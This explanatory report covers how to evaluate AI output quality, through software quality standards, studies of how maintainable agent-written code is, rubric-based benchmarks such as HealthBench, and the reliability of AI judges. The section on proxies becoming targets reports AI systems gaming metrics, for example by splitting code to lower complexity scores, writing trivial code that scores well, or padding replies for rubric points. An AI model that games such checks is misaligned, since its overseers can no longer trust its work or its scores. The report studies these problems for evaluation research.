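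Clarity is hard to measure with an exact check. "The director must understand the summary" is a good requirement, but no known rule can tell from the text alone whether a summary meets it. A limit of 20 words per sentence is easy to check, but an unclear summary can meet it. It is similarly hard to check whether code fits a project. A maintainer can tell contributors to reuse existing functions, but someone has to judge whether an existing function is close enough to the one they need.

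Judgement about what matters is the hardest aspect of quality to specify, because a specification that covered everything important in the contract would already contain the summary. To require a warning about clause 31, for example, the director would have to read the contract and recognise that the clause is important, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

The objection is therefore true only in hindsight. An expert who has seen a poor piece of work can usually express each fault as a broken requirement, but a grader needs the requirements before seeing the work. Requirements can also conflict. The fastest version of a program may be the hardest to read, and listing both speed and readability as requirements doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

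### Nine dimensions of software quality

The best-known attempt to list the dimensions of software quality is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine characteristics. Here is what each might mean for the software that runs the factory.

| Characteristic | A question the factory might ask |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Does it schedule every job, and schedule it correctly? |
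| Performance efficiency | Does it respond quickly on the computers we have? |
| Compatibility | Can it exchange data with the stock system? |
| Interaction capability | Can a new operator find out how to pause a machine? |
| Reliability | Does it keep running through the night shift? |
| Security | Does it stop outsiders from changing the settings? |
| Maintainability | Can a programmer add a machine without rewriting much of it? |
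| Flexibility | Would it cope if the factory doubled in size? |
| Safety | Does it stop a machine safely when a sensor fails? |

Correctness is a small part of this scheme, one of three components of functional suitability alongside completeness (covering all the tasks) and appropriateness (for example, not making the user take unnecessary steps). The standard also defines functional suitability in terms of "stated and implied needs", so meeting the written specification isn't enough. A separate standard covers quality in use, which is about whether people achieve their goals with the product. The 2023 edition revised the list of dimensions, adding safety and replacing usability and portability with interaction capability and flexibility.

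Maintainability has five parts, which *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (2025) lists as modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. The list reminds a reviewer what to look for, but measuring each part is harder. Practitioners consulted for *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) doubted that existing maintainability metrics reflect the effort of maintaining real software. They also thought that some characteristics, including safety and compatibility, belong to a whole system and can't be judged from the code alone.

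AI-written code can do well on one dimension of quality and badly on another, a difference that a single overall score would hide. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve such code. On the security test BaxBench, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code.

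### When ten points aren't always worth the same

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30.

A benchmark score measures the number of tasks passed on an interval scale, since ten more points always means the same number of extra tasks, but it doesn't necessarily measure ability on one. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 60 take a skilled person a few minutes, ten take an hour, ten take a week and the rest take longer. A model that goes from 60 to 70 can now do the hour-long tasks, but to go from 70 to 80 it has to do the week-long ones. If the suite had contained 20 hour-long tasks and none that take a week, the first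 improvement would have raised the score from 60 to 80.

Users may also value the steps differently. Going from 60 to 70 removes a quarter of the failures, and going from 70 to 80 removes a third. Going from 90 to 95 removes half, which may matter more than either of the other steps to someone who has to correct every failure by hand.

Expert ratings are usually ordinal, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose a lawyer rates two summaries from system A at 3 out of 5, and two from system B at 1 and 4. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if a summary rated 4 can go to the client while those rated 1 or 3 need a complete rewrite, B has produced one usable summary and A none. Replacing the ratings 1 to 5 with the values 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 keeps them in the same order but gives B the higher average, 4 against 2.

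The share of summaries rated 4 or above avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the distance between ratings. Repair time also avoids it, because minutes are equal units. To describe how much models have improved, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends putting sample outputs side by side. This gives no number to plot, but readers can see what has changed.

### Static proxies and expert ratings

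A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The usual static proxies for maintainability count features of the code. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, is the number of independent paths through a function, which is normally the number of decisions plus one. A function that gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more makes one decision, so it scores 2. An exception for customers on islands would raise the score to 3. Cognitive complexity adds a penalty when one decision sits inside another, and Halstead volume depends on how many operators and operands the code contains.

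These are exact checks, so they are quick to run and highly reliable, but their validity is much weaker. A function with a separate branch for each month of the year is easy to read but has a complexity of 12, while a dense formula full of abbreviations has a complexity of 1. Proxies for the same quality can also conflict. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) compared AI-written programs that passed a suite's tests with those that failed. The passing programs were generally longer and had more structure, which might suggest they are harder to maintain, but they also had fewer maintainability warnings.

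Experts can notice what these counts miss, such as a confusing name or a function that duplicates another. But when METR's maintainers rejected a patch for poor quality, they were partly predicting that it would cause problems later. Checking such predictions requires tracking what happens to the code afterwards. Several 2026 studies did this, and their results appear to conflict.

### Two-step chains of changes

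The most controlled study is *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, CodeThread, turns an ordinary coding task into two. First, the researchers remove the contents of the functions involved and ask an agent to rewrite them. The new code must pass the tests of existing behaviour without already fixing the issue in the original task. An agent then tries to fix that issue twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the original human ones. The issue, tests and model are the same in both attempts, so only the author of the starting code differs.

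They applied this to 1,377 tasks from four suites, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and suite, the agent solved fewer issues when it started from agent-written code than from human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In three combinations the agent solved more, but the largest gain, 6.2 points, was a single task out of 16. Across all the models, 454 attempts succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of these it was the human-written code. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance, even after accounting for the same task appearing with several models.

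Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors helped to predict which of the two starting versions would work. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value where the human one raised an error. When the agent's version contained a change of this kind, the odds that only the human version would work were 1.83 times as high. Differences in complexity and length between the two versions didn't help to predict which one would work.

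This may not be a difference in maintainability. The tests for the later issue come from the human project, so they may expect the error that the human code raises. In that case, the agent's function was slightly incorrect from the start and the earlier tests didn't detect it. This probably isn't the main explanation, since an AI judge linked the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined. Patel and colleagues also measured only how well agents build on the code, and a person might find different things difficult.

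### Ninety days after merging

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, instead studied 37,623 pull requests that people and five agents made to real projects from December 2024 to July 2025. For each of 26,283 merged pull requests, Kraishan took the file it had altered most and searched the descriptions of the next 90 days of changes to that file for signs that someone had reverted (undone) earlier work.

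By this measure, projects reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether the author is an agent or a person.

Several problems limit this comparison. People chose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have had easier ones. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, in which all the agents together opened 9,750. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them must come from other projects. The search may also have counted reverts of other people's changes to the same file.

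Another of the study's measures, the number of follow-up commits (saved changes to the project) per 100 changed lines, depends heavily on the size of the pull request. Claude Code had a median of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52. If the main file in each typical pull request received 2.6 follow-up commits, Claude Code would score 0.5 and the human 5.0. Most of Claude Code's apparent advantage could therefore come from dividing by a larger number of lines.

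### Following every line

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each one. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at an 11% higher rate than people's lines in the same project (a hazard ratio of 1.11). The plausible range ran from 15% lower to 45% higher, so there may be no difference.

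The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than people's. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The extra maintenance of agents' code was also greater in projects that merged more work without review, by about 6% for a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed merges. This is only an association, and projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways too.

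Separating bug fixes from other changes makes sense because how long a line of code survives is a poor measure of its quality. Programmers often change good code to add a feature, while code that nobody uses can survive for years.

### When the measurement decides the result

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how far such results depend on the method. It applied 88 analyses, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen, to 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. In nearly every analysis, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, although only about half the results were statistically significant. For Devin, which works more independently, the conclusion depended on the analysis.

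Whether Devin's code appeared to last longer than people's depended on how the researchers weighted it. Counting every line equally gave Devin a hazard ratio of 0.90, which suggests that its code lasts longer. But one pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and few of those lines changed. The ratio was 1.19 when every pull request counted equally, which suggests that Devin's code lasts less long than people's.

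How the researchers treated uncertainty mattered even more. A single commit can rewrite a thousand lines, which is closer to one event than to a thousand. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three of the comparisons did, about as many as they would expect by chance. The first method had made the margins of error about 50 times too narrow.

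Comparing different projects is also risky because projects vary so much. In one, 17% of the supervised agents' lines had changed, compared with 93% of people's. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. The projects that used Devin also tended to have more contributors. When Rahman and colleagues compared lines only within the same project, they found no significant difference for Devin in any of the 22 analyses. But only 31 projects had both Devin's and people's code, so they would have missed any difference smaller than about threefold.

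They also applied five earlier studies' methods to their own data, and found that changing one choice could alter each result. For Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes, that choice was how to identify a fix. Rules that looked mainly for keywords in commit messages gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning that agents' code needed fewer fixes, while language models that read the commits gave 1.37, meaning that it needed more. Neither result was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels far better than the keyword rules did, and 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Agents' code may therefore need more bug fixes, but the evidence is weak.

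The studies disagree in large part because they measure different things. Agents' code could change as often as people's and still need more bug fixes, because people's code might change more often for other reasons. Agents' code could also be harder for another agent to build on, even if no one reverts it. CodeThread isolates the effect of who wrote the code, but only over one further change. The field studies capture what happened to the code in practice, but can't fully separate its quality from the choice of task and project. All of them cover agents that developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

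### When a proxy becomes a target

A proxy for quality usually works because ordinary good work affects it. Programmers who write clear code tend to write short functions with few branches, so low complexity is some evidence of clarity. If developers reward low complexity itself, an AI system can lower the complexity score without making the code clearer. It might split one readable function into six fragments, each with an excellent score, and leave the reader to piece them together. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

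Kadam found several cases of gaming in the literature, including code changes that passed a static analyser but did not satisfy human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code because it scored well. Studies often can't detect such gaming, because only 70 of the 628 measured any quality dimension other than the one they were trying to improve.

Kadam then compared repeated revision with best-of-n sampling, allowing both the same number of model calls. In repeated revision, a model receives the analyser's warnings, revises its code and repeats the process. In best-of-n, the model writes several programs and a ranking formula based partly on the analyser's warnings picks one. Repeated revision produced fewer warnings, but AI judges rated the revised code lower for every model. Revision also lowered scores on a popular set of programming tests by up to 9.94 percentage points,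 although this loss did not appear on contest problems published after the models' training. These results show that fewer warnings are poor evidence of better code, though they don't prove that the code became worse, because the AI judges are imperfect proxies for quality.

Companies can make the same mistake with people. Xia and Miller criticise firms that measure their use of AI by lines of code, merged pull requests or even "tokenmaxxing", which means spending as much as possible on AI use. A team can raise all of these numbers by merging code that it will have to repair later.

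Later consequences are harder to game than warnings because they take months to appear and depend on other people, but they would still be risky as a training target. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in newly created files changed at little more than half the rate of other lines. An agent rewarded for code that lasts could therefore learn to put its work in new files, even when changing an existing one would be better. Kadam recommends judging any method on measures that it didn't use to improve its output. For example, a developer who trains an agent to avoid warnings could ask maintainers to review a sample of its code, without using their verdicts in training.

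## Can rubrics and AI judges stand in for experts?

Scoring one model on GDPval's public tasks took about 2,000 hours of expert work, and every new model would need the same. With a rubric, experts decide once what matters in each task and how many points each criterion is worth. An AI judge then marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the points, so the same rubric works for any number of systems.

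### How HealthBench scores a reply

The best-known suite of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and a model has to write "the best possible response to the user's last message", as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

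The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. A typical conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical suite that compares its own design with HealthBench's. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good reply does, and negative ones describe what it should avoid. The score for a reply is

score = points earned / total of the positive points available

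Suppose a user writes that their father has had a tight chest for 40 minutes, and asks whether an antacid would help. A short rubric might score two replies like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Advises against driving him to hospital | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lists other warning signs | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
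| Says the pain is probably indigestion | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Total | 20 available | 13 (65%) | 12 (60%) |

The 20 points available don't include the negative criterion, so a faultless reply scores 100% and a very bad one can score below zero.

Reply A scores higher, although its reassurance might stop the family from calling an ambulance. Any rule that adds up points lets minor merits make up for a serious fault. *WHBench* (2026), a suite on women's health, reduces this problem by penalising serious faults more heavily. A reply gains six points for meeting one safety criterion and loses five for failing it, but loses only one for a formatting fault. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold instead of a simple sum, and Cognition's FrontierCode gives zero to any patch that fails an essential criterion.

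### HealthBench's successors and current scores

Scores on the original HealthBench suite rose quickly. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o3 scored 59.8% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. The chart also shows GPT-4o's scores on two variants of the suite. It scored 0% on HealthBench Hard, which has more challenging conversations, and 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated. The same model's score can therefore vary widely depending on which conversations and criteria are included.

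HealthBench Professional, the main successor, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were looking for models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Doctors who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

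LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, an outside tracker, lists only three models. The highest score is 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI still uses this kind of test, and its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections on HealthBench and on a suite called MentalHealthBench.

These scores don't show that the models give better advice than doctors. Clinicians' replies to the questions in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A reply that short can't meet many criteria, even if it contains the one thing the reader needs to know. But a fuller reply may also be more useful, particularly to a clinician with a complicated case, so the models' advantage could be partly real. Having doctors compare the replies without knowing their source would give better evidence of that than counting criteria.

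### How good is HealthBench's grader?

GPT-4.1 is the grader for the original HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas put both kinds of agreement at 55% to 75%. They also cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader. For a verdict such as "met", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve the verdict it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

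Matching doctors' agreement is an achievement, but it doesn't make one AI judge as good as a panel of doctors. Different doctors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but if GPT-4.1 misreads a type of criterion, it may repeat the mistake across all 5,000 conversations. The comparison also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, whereas most of the 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation. These specific criteria may be easier to mark, since checking whether a reply names a particular drug takes little judgement.

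Some criteria leave much of the judgement to the grader. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which don't specify what counts as overstating or appropriate. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases on HealthBench's criteria about emergency referrals.

### Professional work and legal advice

OpenAI also trained an AI judge, based on GPT-5, to compare pairs of GDPval deliverables as the human graders do. It agreed with a human grader 65.7% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the judge's agreement above chance was only about three quarters of the humans'.

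Agreement also varied by model, which the average doesn't show. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the judge agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and suggest that it may favour text like its own. Agreement was highest on work by weak models, which is easy to tell from a professional's, but developers usually need the most help comparing two strong systems that produce similar work.

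The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code, and struggled with sounds other than speech. The researchers still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring on Chinese law with 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, written by legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the national bar exam. Each criterion has to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and make sense on its own. In one example, a car's owner has mortgaged it to one creditor and pledged it to another, and a garage is holding it over an unpaid repair bill. A model's reply ranked the three claims correctly and earned 26 points. It missed the points for citing articles of the Civil Code, which probably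 matter much less to the owner than they would in a bar exam.

Three experts marked replies from six models to 50 of the questions. On individual criteria, the AI judge agreed with an expert 79.36% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589. Its ranking of the six models matched an expert's on 90% of pairs, so the two ordered one or two of the 15 pairs differently.

The judge's rankings matched those of three other AI judges on about 99% of pairs of models. Some of the difference comes from which models were compared. The AI judges ranked all 18 models in the study, and most of those pairs are easy to put in order because the models' scores ran from 6% to 75%.

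Writing the reference answers and criteria cost about $154,000 for 872 candidate questions, or $177 each. Paying an expert to apply the finished criteria to six models' replies cost about $1.50 per question. At that rate, one expert could have marked all 18 models on the final suite for about $2,900. The AI judge saved a lot of time, but most of the money went on writing the answers and criteria, which still required experts.

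### A scale or a yes-or-no verdict

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) studied the rules that decide who may join a clinical trial, which researchers often loosen when too few patients qualify. Models drafted revised rules from the trial's documents, and GPT-4o scored how closely each draft matched the real revision, from 0 for no overlap to 4 for full equivalence.

The judge agreed with ten experts on this scale with a kappa of 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 for agreement among the experts themselves. When the verdict was a yes or no on whether a draft was acceptable, kappa was only 0.292, with a margin of 0.286, so the judge may have agreed with some experts hardly more often than chance.

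The first kappa uses quadratic weights, so a one-point disagreement counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. Suppose the judge gives a draft 3 and an expert gives it 2. Their scores nearly agree, but if 3 is the lowest acceptable score, the judge accepts the draft and the expert rejects it. The best models averaged about 3.0, so many drafts were probably close to such a cutoff.

The higher figure is relevant to someone comparing models by average score, but the lower one matters more to a trial's organisers, who have to decide whether to use a particular draft.

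### Keeping only the criteria that judges agree on

Another approach is to discard criteria on which AI judges disagree. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected ten AI-written reports on each of 104 questions from users of a financial research service. Language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three AI judges then applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on every report, which left 3,687. They also dropped criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed, which left 2,600.

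Before relying on the AI judges, Luan and colleagues compared them with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. An AI judge agreed with an analyst 84.8% of the time on average, and two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. On the 71% of verdicts where the judges were unanimous and the analysts were too, the two groups agreed 98.67% of the time, though these were presumably the easiest verdicts. The results are good evidence that AI judges can apply clear criteria to financial reports.

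The filter discards good criteria along with bad ones. In 245 of the 616 cases where the judges split, the analysts were unanimous, so the problem may have been the judges rather than the criterion. The filter removes a criterion if the judges split on even one of ten reports. The judges were unanimous on 85% of individual verdicts. If their disagreements had been independent, only 19% of criteria would have survived all ten reports, close to the actual 26%.

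Criteria about insight were also the least stable when the same judge marked a report three times. Its verdict changed on 10.0% of these criteria, compared with 6.9% of those about following instructions. Removing inconsistent criteria is therefore likely to remove more of those about insight. This would shift the suite towards what is easy to check, even though the reader of a financial report probably wants insight most.

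The final criteria also miss any fault that every system shares. If ten AI summaries of the factory contract all left out clause 31, a model that built its criteria from those summaries might never propose one about the clause. If it did, all ten summaries would fail that criterion, and the second filter would drop it. There were only 31 criteria that every report failed, compared with 1,056 that every report met. That could mean that the reports shared few faults, or that the models rarely proposed criteria for things missing from all the reports.

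Luan and colleagues explain that they call the surviving criteria "gold" to mean that they are reproducible and informative, not that anyone has confirmed each one is right. On another 569 verdicts, the judges were unanimous but the analysts weren't, so the filter can also make a contested point look settled.

### Agreement among judges

Developers often combine several AI judges and treat agreement among them as a sign that the verdict is right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. One part of the study compared five AI judges with three human raters on replies to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. It measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

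| What they rated | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the reply contained made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the reply met checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, AI judges agreed with one another as much as people did with each other, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high. On the checkable requirements, it was 88% as high. The judges apparently shared a standard that differed from the human one, so adding more judges brought the average closer to that shared standard. Training them on human ratings spread their scores over more of the scale but didn't bring them much closer to people's.

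These raters weren't necessarily experts, and the judges, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, were not the best of 2026. The results may be less severe in English or with newer models, but the method is useful in any language. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with one person at a time, because an average of several people's ratings is less noisy and easier to match. Using the average of all three raters would have raised the last figure in the table from 0.418 to 0.519, and the judges would have seemed to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

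A natural response to disagreement is to clarify the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five AI judges the rubrics for three collections that people had already rated. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

On the news summaries of SummEval, rewriting the rubric's disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another (alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting the other clauses made little difference. The judges' agreement with experts, measured by rank correlation, didn't detectably change. The estimated change was −0.007, with a plausible range of −0.037 to +0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. On HealthBench, the rewritten rubrics improved neither kind of agreement.

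Clearer wording can lead judges to read a clause the same way, but without human ratings there is no guarantee that experts read it that way too. Small changes to the instructions also matter. HealthBench's official grading prompt gave a macro F1 0.062 lower than just showing the judges its criteria, though Han and Kim hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

*RubricsTree* (2026) reports a much better result for an AI judge of personal health advice. Replacing broad principles with many yes-or-no criteria raised the judge's agreement with six clinical experts from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. A separate human panel had helped prepare the criteria, so the criteria probably contained medical knowledge that the old principles lacked. Han and Kim's editor could only reword existing rubrics. When Han and Kim split their rubrics into lists of smaller criteria, the judges' agreement on SummEval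 fell slightly, so splitting a rubric isn't enough by itself to improve agreement.

### Order, length and a judge's own text

An AI judge that compares two pieces of work may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. Evaluators usually test for this by running each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge's choice changes, the evaluator can record a tie. This problem doesn't arise when a judge marks one piece at a time against a rubric, although the order of the criteria could still matter.

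Rubrics do little to prevent a bias towards length, and may add to it. A longer reply has more chances to meet each positive criterion, and padding loses no points unless a negative criterion covers it. A system can gain points by mentioning everything that might be relevant, even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters loses about six points. The deduction discourages very long replies, but a reply of 1,900 characters still has a large advantage over a clinician's 94-word reply.

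AI judges can also favour their own text, as GDPval's grader may have done. GPT-5.4 graded the replies in HealthBench Professional, and it is also the model behind the top scorer, ChatGPT for Clinicians. Specific criteria leave less room for favouritism than an overall preference does, and GPT-5.4 on its own scored only about a point more than Claude Opus 4.7. But a lead that small would still be worth checking by having another company's model grade the same replies.

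### Experts first, then the judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose validating an AI judge in two stages. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such judges. In the first stage, senior experts assess the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small group turns the interviews into written standards, and other experts apply these independently. If they disagree too much, the group revises the standards and tries again.

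The second stage starts only when the experts agree well enough. Their labels then stay fixed, and developers adjust the judge until it reproduces them or stops improving. This order prevents the developers from changing the standard to suit the judge. The finance filter, by contrast, used criteria chosen for whether AI judges could apply them. Settling the labels first also makes the judge's failures easier to interpret, because if experts can't agree on what "neutral" means, a judge that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

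The company first used the method in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a suite for evaluating AI answers about the news. Experts sorted the sources that AI systems cited into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Revising the guidelines raised the experts' agreement (alpha) from 0.74 to 0.82. Experts who had not worked on the revision then reached 0.83 on about 150 new items. The AI judge's F1 against the experts' final labels was 0.81 when common types counted for more, and 0.75 when all six types counted equally. Goldfarb and colleagues report that a leading model without this preparation did much worse on every measure of source quality.

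These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the judge is as reliable as an expert, because alpha and F1 are different measures. Reporting the judge's alpha against individual experts on the new items would allow a direct comparison. The tests are also small, and independent researchers haven't yet repeated them.

Experts can agree on how to apply a rule even if the rule is wrong. The news standards treat Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as editorially independent. Many journalists would accept that distinction and others would dispute it, but a judge that follows it perfectly will get the top score either way. Where experts continue to disagree for good reasons, Forum AI asks a larger group and finally takes a majority vote. This gives the judge a label to reproduce, but the label doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

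### Faults that nobody put on the list

Written criteria have an advantage over free judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that simple rules often predict outcomes better than clinicians who rely on their overall impression. A rule gives the same evidence the same weight every time, which a doctor at the end of a long shift may not do.

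Meehl also described the main weakness of such rules, which is that they can't use information they weren't built to include. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema nearly every Friday, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg will predict better than the formula.

AI systems can also make mistakes that a rubric doesn't cover. Imagine a summary of the factory contract that meets every criterion. It gives the right notice period and cap, warns about clause 31 and uses plain language. But it also advises the factory to sign now and give notice straight away to get a better price next year. A lawyer would see at once that this advice could leave the factory without the software it runs on. The AI judge gives the summary full marks because no criterion covers the advice.

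A general criterion such as "contains no harmful advice" might catch the tip, but only if the judge knew what harm it could do, which requires much of the lawyer's own knowledge. If the lawyer adds a specific criterion afterwards, the judge must mark the old summaries again before their scores can be compared with new ones.

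## How is an evaluation suite built, and how are the two methods combined?

If a lawyer finds a mistake in the summary that no criterion covers, the evaluation suite has a gap. Much of the work of building a suite is finding such gaps before anyone relies on the scores.

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent and voluntary. NIST's draft guide covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST accepts can't meet every evaluation objective. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). A month later NIST released another draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

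### Deciding what to measure

Suppose the company that makes the factory director's AI system wants a suite for contract summaries. The company needs a more specific question than "How good is it with contracts?" It might measure how often the system, given a supply agreement of up to 60 pages, writes a two-page summary that lets a director with no legal training safely decide whether to sign. This measure doesn't cover employment contracts or negotiation advice, so the score shouldn't be used as evidence about either.

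The company also needs separate scores for the abilities that a good summary requires, because a single score wouldn't show whether the system had copied a figure wrongly, overlooked a risk or written badly. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems test reading, reasoning and arithmetic together. The review suggests letting a model answer with an expression such as 17 × 24 and having the scoring program calculate the result, so that a multiplication error doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

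Of the 445 articles in that review, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages depend on expert judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out suites that companies released without submitting to a conference, so current practice may be better or worse.

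### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which a company can find in its bug tracker or customer complaints. Early changes to a product tend to have large effects, so even a small suite can detect them. But tasks based on past failures are harder than ordinary work, so the pass rate on them is a poor guide to how often customers get a good summary. To estimate that, the company needs a random sample of the contracts customers submit.

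*Measuring what Matters* found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed used random sampling for at least some of their tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Convenient data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, AIME candidates can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

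A suite also needs tasks on which the system should not do what is being tested. If every contract in the suite contained a dangerous exclusion, a system that warned about exclusions in every summary would score well. Anthropic encountered this problem with web search. Testing only questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers added questions the model should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?"

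Developers then have to keep some tasks away from the people who adjust the system. The International Network recommends two to five tasks for initial experiments, 70–80% of the suite for tuning the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Nobody should look at the last group during tuning. Otherwise the instructions may suit those particular contracts, and the score will be higher than the system would get on new ones.

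### Reference solutions and graders

For each task, someone has to produce work that deserves to pass and run it through the graders. If that work fails, either the task or a grader is faulty. It is just as useful to submit work that deserves to fail, such as a blank page or a summary of the wrong contract, and confirm that the graders reject it.

The reference solution is only one of many good answers. To prevent overly strict tests, *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) recommends that suite builders declare which features of the reference solution are required and which are incidental. For the contract suite, a lawyer could list the facts that any good summary must convey instead of writing one model summary. The instructions should also cover everything a grader requires, to avoid underspecified tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified.

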